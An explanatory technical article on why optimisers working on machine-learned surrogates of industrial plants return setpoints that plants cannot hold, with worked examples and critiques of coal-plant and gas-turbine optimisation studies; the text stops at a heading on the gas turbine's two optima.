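# Why optimisers working on learned models of industrial plants return setpoints that cannot be run

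## Setpoints, control layers and models fitted to plant records

Power stations, refineries, cement works and large cooling systems run under automatic control. An operator or a computer chooses a target value, called a setpoint, for a temperature, pressure or flow, and a controller moves valves, pumps or fans until the measurement matches. Plant computers also log the measurements, in some cases every minute for years, and engineers increasingly fit machine-learning models to these logs. A model used in place of the plant is called a surrogate. A solver, a program that searches for the inputs with the lowest predicted cost or the highest predicted output, can try thousands of settings on the surrogate in less time than the plant needs to settle after a single change.

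Optimisers often return setpoints that satisfy every limit the engineers wrote down but do not work in practice. Either the plant cannot hold them, or it holds them and the predicted saving does not appear. This happens partly because of how plant control works, but more because of what plant records leave out.

### The layers of plant control

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints. Engineers split the control of a whole plant into layers by speed, and each layer passes setpoints to the layer below.

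The regulatory layer is the lowest control layer and acts within seconds. It consists mostly of single loops, each with one measurement, one controller and one valve. The controller is usually a PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. In a furnace that heats a stream of oil, one loop adjusts the fuel valve to keep the fuel flow at its setpoint. A slower loop measures the oil's outlet temperature and raises the fuel-flow setpoint when the oil is too cold.

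The supervisory layer works over minutes. It coordinates the loops, keeps valves away from fully open or fully closed, and changes which limits the plant runs against when conditions shift. Many plants build this layer from standard elements such as ratio controllers and selectors. Others use model predictive control, in which a computer predicts the plant's response over a short horizon, works out the best sequence of moves, makes the first one, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements.

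Economic optimisation comes on top, over hours. It normally uses a steady-state model, one that describes the plant after it has settled, and in Skogestad's account it minimises a cost of this form:

cost = (feed price × feed flow) + (energy price × energy use) − (product price × product flow)

This layer does not touch a valve. Its results are setpoints for the supervisory layer.

The arrangement depends on each layer responding faster than the one above it. If a lower layer behaves like a first-order system, it completes 98% of a step change in four time constants, so it has practically settled before the layer above moves again. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that neighbouring layers should differ in speed by a factor of 4 to 10. At a factor of about 3 or less, the layers begin to interact and the plant can oscillate. An optimiser that issues setpoints too often can therefore upset a plant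 even when each setpoint is sound.

According to Skogestad, most plants have no automatic optimisation layer. The slides *Supervisory control* describe real-time optimisation as rare, predictive control as common mainly in refining and petrochemicals, and manual control as still common. A learned optimiser will therefore often take over from an operator who knows the equipment from experience, rather than from an older program whose list of constraints could be copied.

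Guidance from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes trips, which detect an excursion beyond safe limits and bring the equipment to a safe state, from interlocks, which block control actions that might start a hazard. HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of process control, so a bad setpoint should end in a shutdown rather than an explosion. But shutdowns are expensive, and HSE notes that failures in ordinary control can place more demands on the protective system, which raises the overall chance that protection fails.

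### What the columns of a plant record mean

A plant record is a table with a row for each moment and a column for each logged quantity. A model-fitting program treats the columns alike, even though very different things determine their values.

In the furnace, the target oil temperature is a setpoint, which an operator or a higher layer chooses. The fuel valve opening is a manipulated variable, which the equipment adjusts directly. The flue gas temperature is a resulting measurement, which nobody sets. It depends on the fuel, the air, the oil flow and the state of the heat-transfer surfaces. The weather and the composition of the incoming oil are disturbances, which affect the plant but which its controllers cannot change.

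Any of these can be an input to a surrogate, and the decision variables are the inputs that the solver is free to change. Entering a lower flue-gas temperature into a surrogate may well lower the predicted fuel use, but no valve on the plant corresponds to that change. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) sorts logged variables by their relation to a target quantity. A variable may cause the target directly, act on it through other recorded variables, result from it, or merely share a hidden cause with it. In the benchmark's artificial data, every variable that is not a direct cause still shares a hidden cause with the target, so all of them look informative. This is no great problem for prediction, but it is for optimisation, because changing a variable that merely shares a hidden cause with the target does not affect the target.

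A surrogate can also go wrong when it omits a disturbance that affects the plant. Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, simulated a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide. Their surrogate was a neural network that did not take feed composition as an input. When the carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, the methane purity at unchanged settings fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The network's prediction could not change, because its inputs were the same.

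An optimiser's decision variables can include both a setpoint and the variable that the control system manipulates to reach it, as in one study of a cement kiln. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues, 2026) fitted a surrogate for nitrogen oxides to two years of minute-by-minute records and let a solver change seven decision variables, while the flow and chemistry of the raw material stayed fixed. Two of the seven were the pressure at the kiln inlet and the speed of a large fan. On this kiln, the control system holds the inlet pressure at a setpoint by adjusting that fan. The solver could therefore choose the pressure setpoint and the fan speed independently.

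Fayaz and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that the same fan speed can give different pressures, depending on the fuel rate, the air leaking into the system and the raw-material feed. This is true, but the raw-material feed is fixed in their problem and the leakage is not something anyone sets. Once the solver has also set the fuel and the other air flows, fan speed and pressure have little freedom to vary independently.

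### The optimisation problem

With these distinctions in place, the general problem is short:

minimise f(x, d) over x

subject to gⱼ(x, d) ≤ 0 for every constraint j

and Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every decision variable i

Here x lists the decision variables and d lists the current values of the disturbances. The objective f might be predicted fuel use per unit of output, and one of the constraints g might be predicted emissions minus the permitted level. To maximise a quantity, one minimises its negative. The last line gives the box bounds, which set a lower and an upper limit on each decision variable but do not restrict their combinations.

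Both f and g come from fitted models, so only the box bounds are exact. An error in f can make a poor point look good, while an error in g moves the boundary, so the optimiser can accept a point that breaks the real limit. Engineers often allow for errors in g by leaving a margin, called a back-off. Rebello and colleagues, for example, required the predicted purity to clear its limit by 2 percentage points.

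Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, describe how fitting adjusts a model's parameters with the inputs fixed by the records, while optimisation varies the inputs with the parameters fixed. The model was therefore made accurate on inputs from the plant's operation, but it now has to predict at inputs the solver chooses. This applies both to solvers that follow derivatives and to gradient-free solvers, which use only function values (Neufang, Pajak and colleagues, 2024, *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering*).

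### Three meanings of "feasible"

Fayaz and colleagues complain that earlier work on kilns could yield solutions that are "mathematically optimal yet operationally infeasible". Engineers use "feasible" in at least three senses, so a solution can be feasible in one sense, as any optimum must be, and infeasible in another.

A point is *solver-feasible* if it satisfies the inequalities above. These involve only the fitted functions and the box bounds, so the solver can check them exactly.

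A solver-feasible point need not be *physically possible*, meaning allowed by the laws of nature. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) reports an early run in which the best engine had negative emissions. Misener and Biegler give the general reason in *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization*. A surrogate that replaces the equations of a whole plant no longer calculates mass or energy balances, and will likely violate them outside the range of its data. They add that if surrogates for single units are linked by exact balances, mass and energy are at least conserved between units.

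A point is *reachable* if the control system can bring the plant to it and keep it there. Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues (2024), in *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking*, make this precise for a linear system with state x, control input u and output y. A setpoint yₛ is reachable if some steady state goes with it, so that

xₛ = A xₛ + B uₛ and yₛ = C xₛ + D uₛ,

and if xₛ and uₛ also respect the limits on states and inputs. (The matrices A, B, C and D describe the system.) The first requirement is partly a matter of counting. With more outputs to hold than inputs to move, only some combinations of setpoints are reachable, however generous the limits. A furnace with one fuel valve and nothing else to adjust cannot hold both its oil temperature and its flue-gas temperature at freely chosen values.

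An example from the same report shows that a controller may be able to reach a setpoint but not hold it against a small disturbance. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u, the state x doubles at each step and a control input u, which must lie between −1 and 1, is added. The state x = 1 is a steady state with u = −1, but the input is then at its limit, so the controller can never bring the state back down. If a small disturbance nudges the state to 1.01, it goes to 1.02, then 1.04, then 1.08, and keeps growing even with u = −1. Limon and colleagues therefore exclude setpoints that lie exactly on a limit.

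Skogestad thinks it is a misunderstanding to object that different control layers use inconsistent models, because the lower layers follow their setpoints and bring the plant to the state the top layer specifies. This seems right at steady state, provided that the setpoints are reachable. His paper also notes an exception, which is that a controller cannot hold the cost below its true minimum. Engineers create the same problem if they use the predicted optimum of an over-optimistic surrogate as a setpoint.

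When a plant cannot reach a setpoint, its response depends on the controller. In a simple loop, the valve runs to its end stop and the measurement stays short of the target. Some predictive controllers instead steer towards a reachable substitute. *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (2024) describes such a design, which penalises the distance between the substitute and the requested setpoint. The plant stays stable, but it settles at a point that the optimiser did not choose, and whose cost and emissions the optimiser may never have calculated.

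### Two inputs that always move together

The problems described so far can arise even if the surrogate is quite accurate over the recorded range, because they come from requesting the wrong thing from the plant. Plant records add another problem, as a very small example shows.

Suppose that two pumps feed one pipe. Let x₁ and x₂ be their outputs, scaled so that 0 is off and 1 is full, and let the total flow be

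y = x₁ + x₂.

The control system has always run the pumps in step, so x₁ = x₂ in every row of the record. Now consider the model

y = 3x₁ − x₂.

With both pumps at half output, the true flow is 1 and the model gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. At full output, the true flow and the model's prediction are both 2. The two formulas agree on every row of the data, but the model's formula is absurd because it implies that the second pump reduces the flow.

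A solver that maximises the predicted flow, with each pump's setting limited to between 0 and 1, will turn the first pump fully on and the second one off. The model predicts a flow of 3 at this setting, but the true flow is 1. Running both pumps at full output would give 2, so the solver's setting produces half the flow that the plant could already achieve.

Some fitting methods would avoid the absurd formula, and one that prefers small coefficients picks x₁ + x₂ here. But it would also pick x₁ + x₂ if the truth were 3x₁ − x₂, because the records are identical in the two cases. The choice between the formulas therefore depends on the fitting method, not the data. An engineer would spot the wrong sign on a pump at once, but few would spot the equivalent error inside a neural network with a few dozen inputs.

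Testing does not help either. The usual test is to fit the model to a random selection of rows and measure its error on the rest. Those remaining rows come from the same plant under the same control system, so x₁ = x₂ in them too, and the absurd model scores perfectly. Testing on the most recent months instead would change nothing unless somebody had started running the pumps differently.

Real inputs seldom move in perfect step, but the conclusion still holds when they are strongly correlated. If the two inputs have equal spread and a correlation of 0.98, the wrong model still explains about 96% of the variation in y, which many engineers would accept. With noisy measurements, an ordinary least-squares fit estimates the combined effect of the two inputs about ten times as precisely as the difference between their effects. A solver uses that difference to evaluate moving one input without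 the other.

Good operation normally produces such correlations. Rebello and colleagues note that historical inputs often correlate strongly because the control system and operating practice move them together. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022) adds that cautious operators stay near a few settings known to work, and that there is good reason to keep a plant close to a well-designed operating point. The resulting data set can be very large but contain very little variation. Two years of minute-by-minute logging gives about a million rows, which may contain hardly any information about the effect of changing one pump alone.

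Rebello and colleagues could avoid the problem because they had a simulator. They chose their training points with a sampling design that keeps the correlation between inputs low. In their two-variable illustration the correlation is −0.02, whereas a plainer design happened to give 0.82. They also split their data at random. Because their test points are scattered over the whole box, the test score gives some indication of the model's accuracy throughout it. A random split of plant records tests the model only under conditions in which the plant has already run.

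### How little of the box the data fill

Box bounds limit each input separately, so they can allow combinations that the plant has never run. Each pump had run anywhere between 0 and 1, so the setting (1, 0) violates neither bound. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) found that the vast majority of earlier publications limited their models' inputs with a box, although industrial data usually do not fill one.

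For two variables the gap is easy to calculate. Suppose that the data form an elliptical cloud with correlation r, and draw the box that just encloses the ellipse. Rescale the axes so that the box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Its area is then 4, and the area of the ellipse is π√(1 − r²), so the ellipse covers a share

(π/4) √(1 − r²)

of the box. With no correlation the share is 79%. With r = 0.98 the square root is 0.199, and the share drops to about 16%.

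The share falls sharply as variables are added. With n variables it is (Vₙ/2ⁿ)√det R, where Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and det R is the determinant of the correlation matrix.

| Decision variables | Share of the box, no correlation | Share of the box, every pair at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.17% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 0.00008% |

The cloud fills less of the box as variables are added, for two reasons. A box has more corners in higher dimensions, and a rounded cloud misses all of them, which accounts for the middle column. Each new variable also multiplies the determinant by the fraction of its variation that the other variables cannot predict. If they predict it almost completely, the cloud is almost flat in the new direction, while the box keeps its full width. A box around a handful of coupled plant variables is mostly empty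 space, even though real records are not exact ellipses and few plants have seven inputs that all correlate at 0.98. The surrogate still returns a definite prediction everywhere in that box.

The corners also lie at different distances from the data, although box bounds treat them alike. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a data cloud, giving more weight to departures from the usual correlations. If the bounds are two standard deviations on each side of the mean, again with r = 0.98, the corner where both inputs are high is at a distance of about 2, and the corner where one is high and the other low is at 20.

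### Why the solver ends up in the empty part

This matters mainly because solvers do not tend to stay near the data. They rank solver-feasible points only by predicted value, and the problem as written above has no term for whether the plant has ever run near x. If a point with no similar rows in the data has a better predicted value than a point with ten thousand, the solver picks the first.

Models often predict better results at unfamiliar operating points than at familiar ones. A linear model over a box always has an optimum at a corner. More flexible models can swing widely where no data constrain them, and a search for the lowest value picks out the downward swings. Misener and Biegler therefore treat extrapolation as the likely outcome of optimising over a surrogate. The same behaviour occurs in other engineering fields. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*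 (2026) warns that an optimiser may exploit model errors and find designs with high predicted but poor true performance.

Schweidtmann and colleagues measured the effect on test functions whose true values they knew. In one case the data formed a banana shape, and the solver could search anywhere inside their convex hull, which included the empty hollow of the banana. It chose a point in that hollow, where the network predicted −5.2 for the quantity being minimised and the true value was about +3.3. Errors of this size come from regions without data. Keeping the solver among the data does not remove the problem entirely, because picking the best of many slightly wrong predictions favours points whose predicted values are better than their true ones.

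Fayaz and colleagues tried to keep the optimised settings for the cement kiln close to past operation. They limited each variable to within 5% of its starting value and penalised solutions that broke the correlations in the records or left the region where the kiln had run. Across 3,761 trials at normal emission levels, the surrogate predicted an average cut of 34% in nitrogen oxides. They cite a 98% similarity to recorded operating points as evidence that the new settings were practical. However, that score adds up differences one variable at a time, and the 5% limit already raises it, so it provides rather little evidence that the kiln could hold the specific combination of fan speed and inlet pressure that the solver returned.

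## A 660 MW coal plant optimised with a gradient-free solver

In a March 2025 study, Ashraf, Dua and Debnath optimised the settings of a 660 MW coal-fired unit to raise its thermal efficiency (the share of the coal's heat that it turns into electricity) and lower its turbine heat rate (the heat the turbine takes in for each kilowatt-hour). A solver working on fitted models first returned settings that the researchers judged impossible to run. They added a constraint taken from the data and solved the problem again, and the plant ran close to the new settings. This test on a working plant gives firmer evidence than a similarity score calculated from old records.

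### The records and the two models

The dataset contains 1,278 hourly records, equivalent to about 53 days of continuous running. Nine operating variables describe the unit: coal flow, total air flow, main steam pressure, main steam flow, feedwater temperature, generated power, main steam temperature, reheat steam temperature and condenser vacuum. Main steam goes from the boiler to the turbine. Reheat steam has already passed through part of the turbine and returned to the boiler for more heat. The first six variables rise and fall together, and many pairs among them have a correlation above 0.9. The two steam temperatures and the vacuum do not follow that pattern.

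Ashraf and colleagues fitted one model for efficiency and another for heat rate with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted decision trees. The efficiency model explained 96% of the variation in its training rows, with a root-mean-square error of 0.2 percentage points. On test rows, which were not used in training, it explained 88%, with an error of 0.38 points. The heat-rate model's error rose from 22.3 kJ/kWh in training to 69.5 in testing. Both models are decent predictors, but the error roughly doubles for efficiency and triples for heat rate on the test rows. The study reports an efficiency gain of 0.64 points, which is less than twice the efficiency model's test error for a single hour.

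The team also computed 95% prediction intervals using conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on rows kept out of the fitting. Its guarantee applies to new rows that resemble the old ones. The optimum doesn't meet that condition because the solver picked it for its high predicted value, so tight intervals on the test data are little evidence that the model's prediction there is accurate.

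### How COBYLA searches

The solver was COBYLA, short for Constrained Optimization BY Linear Approximations, which M. J. D. Powell published in 1994. It is a gradient-free solver, as Ragonneau (2022) explains in *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software*, and this suits boosted trees, whose predictions have no usable slope. With n decision variables it works on n + 1 points at a time, the corners of a shape called a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). Nine variables therefore need ten points. The search begins with a starting point and one more point for each variable, shifted by a chosen radius, and then repeats these steps:

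1. Evaluate the objective and the constraints at the corners.
2. Fit a linear function exactly through the objective's values, and another through the values of each constraint.
3. Using these linear functions, find the point with the best objective that satisfies the constraints and lies within the current radius of the best point so far. If no point can do both, reduce the worst violation instead.
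4. Evaluate the real objective and constraints at the new point and let it replace a corner. If the simplex has become too flat to give a reliable slope, move one corner out at right angles to the face opposite it.
5. When steps of this size stop bringing improvement, halve the radius. Stop once it reaches a chosen minimum.

The radius is a trust region in the sense that it limits the next step. It never grows during a run, as *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization* (2020) notes, but it does not keep the solver near the data, because it is measured from the best point so far. If every variable runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1, ten successful steps in one direction can cross the entire box. Starting from a historical operating point keeps the solver near the data only for the first few steps.

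Another reason the radius gives no protection is that the "real" objective in step 4 is the XGBoost prediction. The procedure therefore checks COBYLA's linear functions against the trees, but never checks the trees against the power station. A trust region can help with errors in the trees only if measurements from the plant determine its size, as they do in some methods that use feedback from the running process.

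COBYLA was a defensible choice. In Ragonneau's comparison of Powell's five solvers on unconstrained test problems, it did worst when the function values were exact, but it beat the other four when random noise was added and only a rough solution was required. Ragonneau had no theory to explain this. A stepped surface has something in common with a noisy one, but COBYLA's search is local. If all ten corners fall on one flat piece of the surface, the fitted slope is zero and the radius shrinks until the run ends. The answer therefore depends on the starting point, and Ashraf and colleagues ran the solver from 219 points in the plant's records.

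### Favourable leaves that never occurred together

A decision tree applies a series of tests to each input, such as whether the steam pressure exceeds some threshold, until the input reaches a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction, which is an average of recorded values. The outermost leaves extend indefinitely, so the prediction stays constant however far the input moves beyond the data. Because its predictions are averages, a single tree cannot predict an efficiency above the highest on record.

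Boosting removes that limit. The fitting program builds trees in sequence, and each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) writes the final prediction as the sum of all the trees, each a function that is constant on each leaf. A solver can choose inputs that land in the best leaf of one tree and the best leaf of another, even if those leaves belong to hours that had nothing in common.

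Two trees are enough to show this. Suppose a plant has run at three load levels, with scaled steam pressure equal to scaled air flow each time, and recorded efficiencies of 41% at low load, 40% at middle load and 42% at high load. (The middle figure might be low because the plant happened to burn poor coal in those hours.) The program starts from the average, 41. The first tree adds 1 if the pressure is above 0.65 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise, which are the average errors on each side of the split. The second tree fits the remaining errors, adding 0.5 if the air flow is below 0.35 and subtracting 0.25 otherwise.

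| Operating point | Pressure | Air flow | Pressure tree | Air-flow tree | Prediction | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 41.0% | 41% |
| Middle load | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 40.25% | 40% |
| High load | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1 | −0.25 | 41.75% | 42% |
| Solver's choice | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.5 | 42.5% | never run |

The model's predictions are within 0.25 points of every record. However, its optimum combines the steam pressure of high load with the air supply of low load, a combination the plant has never run. The model predicts a higher efficiency there than any in the data, but a real boiler would have too little air to burn its fuel properly.

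Pressure and air flow are equal in every row, so the first tree could have split on air flow instead and divided the data identically. As with the two pumps, the records give no basis for choosing one variable over the other, but the optimum depends on the choice. XGBoost models usually contain many trees, each scaled down and each with several splits, so there are far more combinations than in this example.

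*Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded* (2018) warns that optimising over a tree model can produce "false optima" because the fitted function differs from the truth. *ENTMOOT* (Thebelt, 2020) says tree models are unpopular for decision-making partly because they lack a reliable uncertainty measure. Disagreement among the trees can fail as a warning because, according to *Multi-Objective Constrained Optimization for Energy Applications via Tree Ensembles* (2021), intervals built from it can be narrow where data are scarce. Trees can agree far from the data merely because their outermost leaves extend there.

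### What the solver returned for the coal plant

Ashraf and colleagues first gave COBYLA only box bounds, which limit each variable separately. To compare its 219 solutions with the 219 historical starting points, they scaled the variables and calculated the Cramér–von Mises statistic for pairs of variables within each set. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions. For steam pressure and air flow, it was 0.134 in the starting points, where the scaled distributions almost coincided, and 30.188 in the solutions. For steam pressure and generated power, it rose from 0.050 to 3.293.

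In the usual two-sample form of the statistic, with 219 values in each set, the maximum is about 36.5, reached when every value in one set is below every value in the other. A result of 30 is therefore close to complete separation. The solver had put most of its scaled pressures on one side of most of its scaled air flows, although the two had always covered their ranges together.

The statistic compares the two lists of values regardless of which pressure went with which air flow. Pressures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 paired with air flows of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would score zero. A low value therefore does not establish that a relationship holds, though a high value is good evidence that it has broken. The team's scatter plots partly make up for this because they show the pairs.

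The predicted performance was also suspicious. The best efficiency in the plant's data was 42.35% and the lowest heat rate was 7,575 kJ/kWh, and the solutions found with box bounds alone had values far from both. The researchers attribute this to the solver's greedy search and the lack of any constraint tying solutions to the distribution of the variables. They conclude from the mismatch in the distributions that the existing control layer could not implement these solutions. They did not test the settings on the plant, which is understandable because doing so would have starved the boiler of air.

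### One load demand moves six variables

The way such a unit runs strengthens the case for their conclusion. When the grid needs more power, the control system raises the coal feed. Air, feedwater and steam flow have to rise too, because more coal needs more air to burn and more water to take up the heat. AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent Technologies Reshape Operational Flexibility of Coal-Fired Power Plants* describes coordinated control of boiler and turbine as a way to change load faster. This coordination produces the high correlations in the data.

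Six of the nine columns therefore mainly record one decision, the load. At a given load, operators can adjust the rest of the six only slightly, for example by running with a little more or less air for the same coal. If a solver can set all six separately in the surrogate, it has degrees of freedom that the plant does not have.

Coal flow and generated power are the clearest case. Engineers ordinarily calculate a unit's thermal efficiency as

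efficiency = power generated / (coal flow × heat per kilogram of coal)

At 660 MW and 41.5% efficiency, the unit burns about 260 tonnes an hour of coal that releases 22 MJ/kg. If a solver keeps the power at 660 MW but lowers the coal to 247 tonnes an hour, the formula gives an efficiency of 43.7%. An operator cannot set both values independently, because the power results from burning the coal. A more accurate surrogate would not help, as with the furnace's flue-gas temperature.

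Treating generated power as a decision variable causes a second difficulty, because the grid determines how much the plant must produce. Efficiency varies with load, and in this plant's records it is moderately correlated with power. A solver that is free to change the load can improve the predicted efficiency simply by moving to a better load, which does not help an operator who has been told to produce 500 MW.

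Even coal flow alone cannot be adjusted smoothly. According to Ashraf and colleagues, six mills grind and supply the coal, each with an upper limit. When demand requires another mill, starting it disturbs the fuel supply and combustion until it has settled. That disturbance affects the steam and the feedwater pump, and therefore the steam pressure. The pressure also responds to the turbine's governing valve, to the cleaning of soot from the boiler tubes, and to the water that the control system sprays into the steam to hold its temperature. The solver represents coal flow and steam pressure as one number each, although the plant has to switch mills and adjust sprays to produce them.

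The same control system makes it harder to interpret the variables with low correlations. The researchers treat these as independent, meaning operators can set them to different values at the same load. That is broadly right for main steam temperature, which is a setpoint. But a controller that keeps a temperature nearly constant at every load will also produce a low correlation with load, and the records will then contain little about what happens when the temperature changes. Operators only partly control condenser vacuum, because it also depends on the temperature of the cooling water.

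### A cap on the gap between correlated variables

Their remedy is simple. They scale each correlated variable and require

|x′ᵢ − x′ᵢ₊₁| < τ

where x′ᵢ and x′ᵢ₊₁ are scaled values of correlated variables and τ is a tolerance that a human operator chooses. This is why they call the method human-in-the-loop. COBYLA handles the constraint easily, because it amounts to two linear inequalities and the solver's linear approximations of it are exact.

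The team solved the problem for tolerances from 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05. The Cramér–von Mises figure for pressure and power stayed below 1 throughout. The figure for pressure and air flow stayed below 1 up to a tolerance of 0.15, but from 0.20 upwards the two variables began to separate again and it reached 6.596. Tight tolerances gave lower predicted efficiencies, and above 0.10 the solver's results moved towards the best efficiency and heat rate on record.

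If the cap applies to every pair among six variables, doubling the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.30 gives the solver some 27 times as much room, from 0.04% of the box formed by their ranges to about 1.1%. But the formula as written links each variable only to the next in the list, so the first and last of six could differ by five times the tolerance, or 0.75 of the full range when τ is 0.15. The paper says that it expands the inequality for all correlated features, which may mean every pair. Anyone copying the method should check that the cap covers every pair.

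The cap also assumes that the scaled variables should be equal. This works when they all move through their ranges in proportion, but fails for a boiler that holds its steam pressure constant above a certain load. If the scaling uses each variable's minimum and maximum, a single outlier can stretch a variable's range and shift all its ordinary values away from those of the others. The constraint also doesn't cover the steam temperatures or the vacuum, so the solver can still take them to their bounds in any combination.

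Schweidtmann and colleagues describe two kinds of more general penalty for tree models, one based on the distance to the nearest data and the other on the distance to a flat subspace that contains the data. *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded* uses the subspace kind, with principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most. In a coal plant the main direction would be load. The paper notes that its penalty can do poorly on clustered data, because a point can lie in the subspace and still be far from any observation. A unit that spends most of its time at a few load levels would produce such clusters. The later gas-plant work uses a Mahalanobis constraint, which takes the correlations from the data instead of assuming that the scaled values are equal.

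My own arithmetic above suggests a more serious limit of the cap, though.

Suppose the recorded loads ran from half to full power, so that coal flow varied by roughly 130 tonnes an hour. A tolerance of 0.05 then lets the solver enter 6.5 tonnes an hour less coal at full power. This raises the efficiency given by the formula by about one percentage point, which is more than the gain reported from the trial. The cap removes the absurd combinations, but it still allows slightly impossible ones, and their apparent saving can be as large as the real one engineers are looking for.

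### The trial on the plant

For the trial, Ashraf and colleagues had the plant run close to solutions found with the cap and averaged the measurements over ten minutes. Power and air flow held steady. Steam pressure and coal flow varied more, which the researchers attribute to the mills and the other control actions described above. The requested pressures and coal flows still fell within the 95% intervals around the measured averages. A wide interval makes that test easier to pass, but the plant did run near the requested settings. This is fair evidence that the capped solutions were reachable, and few studies of this kind offer as much.

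The evidence for the gain is much weaker. The paper gives these comparisons between the models' predictions and the plant:

| Trial result | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest measured efficiency | 40.82% | 42.43% | +1.61 points |
| A lower measured efficiency | 41.61% | 41.55% | −0.06 points |
| Lowest measured heat rate | 7,775 kJ/kWh | 7,499 kJ/kWh | −276 kJ/kWh |

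An optimiser's predictions are usually too optimistic, but in this test the plant's measured efficiency was 1.61 points higher than predicted. That difference is more than four times the efficiency model's test error, and the heat-rate difference is about four times the heat-rate model's test error. Something the models did not capture raised the measured efficiency by that much. If it could add 1.61 points in one test, it could also account for an average gain of 0.64 points.

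It is also unclear what baseline the 0.64-point gain is measured against. The paper reports the figure right after comparing measured efficiencies with predicted ones, and the mean heat-rate reduction of 93 kJ/kWh follows a similar comparison. Its description of the trial doesn't name an earlier period or hours at the same load as a baseline. Both figures can naturally be read as average differences between measurement and prediction. If so, they describe the models' errors and don't show whether the plant improved. The gas-plant study, *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* (2025), is clearer because it compares its optimised efficiency with the plant's operation at the same power.

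Even if the baseline was the plant's ordinary operation, the load would have to match, since efficiency varies with it, and so would the coal. *Big-Data-Mining-Based Improved K-Means Algorithm for Energy Use Analysis* studied a 600 MW coal unit over three months, during which the heat content of its coal ranged from 21.35 to 22.15 MJ/kg, a spread of nearly 4%. It treats coal quality and ambient temperature as at least as important to coal consumption as the unit's internal settings, and notes that coal is hard to analyse in real time. If the efficiency calculation uses an out-of-date heat content, a change of that size looks like a change of about 1.5 points in efficiency, which is more than twice the reported gain and close to the largest surprise in the trial.

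Ten minutes is also a short interval because coal needs time to pass through the mills and burn. AlphaGalileo lists the slow response of coal feeding among the constraints on flexible operation. While a boiler is still settling, the power measured in one interval partly reflects fuel from an earlier one. The heat rate offers little independent support, because it is closely related to efficiency and both use the same power measurement.

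The researchers nevertheless apply the 0.64-point efficiency gain to 56 similar units in six countries and estimate a lifetime saving of 156.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of a later journal version, gives 60.2 million tonnes for the same gain and number of plants. The estimate evidently depends heavily on assumptions beyond the trial result, and both figures assume that the gain is real and would carry over to plants with different coal, equipment and operators.

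A better trial could be small. Operators could alternate between their usual settings and the optimised ones at the same load, wait for the boiler to settle after each change, and sample the coal. If hourly efficiencies scatter by about 0.38 points, the models' test error, then with seven hours on each group of settings, a true gain of 0.64 points would be about three standard errors. Slow drifts in coal quality or weather would require more hours, but switching often would spread their effect over both groups.

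## A 395 MW gas turbine optimised with neural networks

*Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used smooth neural networks and a gradient-based solver on a gas turbine, and the solver again returned settings that no operator could run. The coal study had used boosted trees and a gradient-free solver on a boiler, so the problem is not limited to those methods.

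### The turbine and its three networks

The turbine can deliver 395 MW, and the records cover operation from 185 MW upwards. A compressor pushes air into a combustion chamber, natural gas burns there, and the hot gases drive the turbine. The surrogates have nine inputs: the fuel flow, the pressure and temperature of the air leaving the compressor, the fuel temperature at two points, the exhaust temperature, and the temperature, pressure and humidity of the outside air.

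Operators can adjust only some of these variables. Fuel flow is a manipulated variable, the weather is a disturbance, and the exhaust temperature is a measured result. The compressor's outlet pressure and temperature also depend largely on the load and the weather. Ashraf and colleagues kept the weather variables within tight bounds near their averages. They also required the predicted power to match a chosen value, so the solver could not improve efficiency by moving to a different load, as it could in the coal study.

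Three separate networks, each with one hidden layer, predict efficiency, power and heat rate. On test rows, the efficiency network explained 96% of the variation, with an error of 0.40 percentage points. The heat-rate network explained 97%, with an error of 99 kJ/kWh, and the power network was almost perfect, with an error of 1.16 MW. These errors are barely larger than those in training. By the usual standards, the networks are better models than the coal plant's trees, whose errors doubled or tripled on test rows.

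The solver was SNOPT, which uses sequential quadratic programming. At each step it calculates the derivatives of the objective and constraints, builds a simpler problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, solves it, and moves towards that solution. This finds an optimum of a smooth function efficiently, but like COBYLA, SNOPT uses only the fitted models and does not check them against the plant.

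### Two optima at 390 MW

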